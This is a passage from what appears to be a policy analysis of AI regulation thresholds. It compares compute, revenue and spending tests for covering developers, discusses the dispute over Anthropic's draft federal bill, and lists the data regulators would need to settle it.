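No authority could inspect every hiring tool, so enforcement would depend largely on providers classifying their own systems honestly. But regulators would get more help from the public than under a compute threshold, because a rejected applicant can complain about a hiring tool, while almost nobody outside a company can tell if it has miscounted its training compute.

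### A biological threshold and university laboratories

A lower threshold for biological models would shift much of the burden from technology companies to universities, which build most of these models. The United States and China produce the majority, according to Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models, but many other countries contribute a few each. Of the models whose developers the survey identified, 29 per cent involved more than one country. For those, a law would have to settle which partner reports, and to which government.

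The same paperwork would take up a much larger share of a university laboratory's budget than of a large company's. If a university had to spend 333 hours a year on reporting, at $60 an hour, it would pay about $20,000, more than a quarter of the $70,000 that a run of 10^23 operations costs at Heim and Koessler's prices. For a company training a model with 10^26 operations, $20,000 would be about 0.03 per cent of the chip cost.

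Few biological models are above 10^23 so far, so the total cost would be small at first unless legislators lowered the line.

Open release makes enforcement harder. A regulator can require a laboratory to file a report before publishing a model's weights, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In Epoch AI's survey, developers had published the weights of about 23 per cent of the models and the code for running about 58 per cent. Just 3.8 per cent were available only through an online interface that the developer could monitor or shut off.

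A revenue floor of $500 million would protect these laboratories, but it would defeat most of the purpose of a biological threshold. If the floor counted only revenue from AI, it would exempt almost every university and research institute. The Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, is a non-profit, and the company behind ESM3 is a start-up. Google, which developed AlphaFold 3, would be one of the few developers still covered. A floor that counted all revenue would exempt fewer developers, since some large research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. A legislator who wants to cover biological models therefore has to accept some burden on small laboratories, but could reduce it by requiring much less information from them.

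### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

A similar argument about small developers arose over general-purpose models in autumn 2026. On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal bill on frontier AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

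Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones.

The hundredfold gap may be about right for the very largest models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative post on LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10^27 training operations for a leading 2026 model. But Anthropic has since disclosed that some models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26. That is less than ten times the proposed line, and a threshold of 10^27 would not cover those models.

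Sacks would be right about start-ups if the bill relied on compute alone. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. On the price trend they cite, that would fall below $1 million by 2030, which thousands of companies could afford.

However, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), on which Anthropic based the draft, recommends covering only large developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. A developer counts as large if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Baker Botts attributes these size conditions to the framework, not to the bill, so they protect start-ups only if the bill's text includes them.

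The table below applies three tests to invented developers of general-purpose models.

| Invented developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Compute above 10^25 only | Anthropic's framework | Spending above $1 billion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | $150 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Growing software company | 2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $400 million | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
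| Richly funded start-up with few sales | 5 × 10^25 | $20 million | $1.2 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large, very efficient laboratory | 8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | $3 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

The framework's size conditions would exempt the small start-up that Sacks seems to have in mind. If the start-up later trained a model using more than 10^26 operations but stayed below both size limits, it would still be exempt under the framework but would have some duties under the state laws.

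Sacks's worry about the future has some basis, though. As more software companies add AI to their products, more of them will earn $500 million from it. Whether the framework covers them depends on what counts as developing a model. Suppose such a company fine-tunes an open model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. If the original compute counts, the framework would cover the company even though it did very little training itself. A rule like the EU's one-third rule for modified models would prevent this. The framework would also have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry.

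Anthropic had already moved its proposed revenue floor in the direction Sacks wants. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, invited start-ups to comment on where the floor should be and gave about $100 million as an example. The June framework set the floor at five times that amount. Other federal proposals also exempt small firms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft Great American AI Act adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer.

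Most of the criticism of Anthropic's draft came from people who wanted a stronger bill. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) collects complaints that it would override important state laws and make dangerous models too hard to block. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was an attempt to put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and promised changes to the section on state laws (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). None of the four main criticisms he addressed was about the compute threshold. By 20 October, the company had said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

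### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute condition to solve the start-up problem. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They think only five to ten US firms develop frontier AI. The law would cover the efficient laboratory in the table, which the other two tests miss.

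They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI company is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models and the software around them. It can also create risks that don't come from any one model, for example by failing to protect a secret training method or to vet its staff.

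Regulating the developer could also reduce paperwork. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is difficult when companies constantly fine-tune and combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found. Between those reports, companies would also report any decision likely to add a major capability or a serious risk.

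A spending threshold would probably be easier to enforce than a compute threshold, because tax authorities and auditors already examine company accounts. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience treating companies under common control as one. The law would also have to define which spending counts. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act defines it broadly, including training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however a company records the costs.

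The main weakness of this approach is that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and admit they have no very good answer. They also discuss a compromise in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law. This would cover a small laboratory that trained a very large model, but not one that built a dangerous model with little compute.

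### Figures that would settle the dispute

Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly about facts that a regulator could collect. The regulator would need to know the AI revenue and research spending of every developer with a model above 10^25 operations, and how much of the compute each developer used itself. The EU's AI Office could ask for these figures. If 30 developers were above the line and 20 of them were below both of Anthropic's size limits, a compute threshold alone would apply mostly to smaller firms. If only two were below both limits, adding the size limits would change little for now. Repeating the count each year would show whether the law was starting to cover the companies Sacks worries about.

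Legislators also need to know what compliance costs. California's law has applied since January 2026, so the state could ask developers how many hours they have spent complying and compare large companies with small ones. The EU's database of high-risk systems should eventually show how many systems are registered and how many exemptions providers claim. A survey of those providers could test the Commission's cost estimates, especially for firms that previously had no quality management system.

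Regulators can't judge an exemption by costs alone. They would also have to record how many serious incidents involve exempt developers' models. If there were almost none, a high floor would save small firms money at little risk. If those models were involved in a large share of the incidents, legislators would have good reason to lower the floor or give small developers a few cheap duties, such as reporting incidents.
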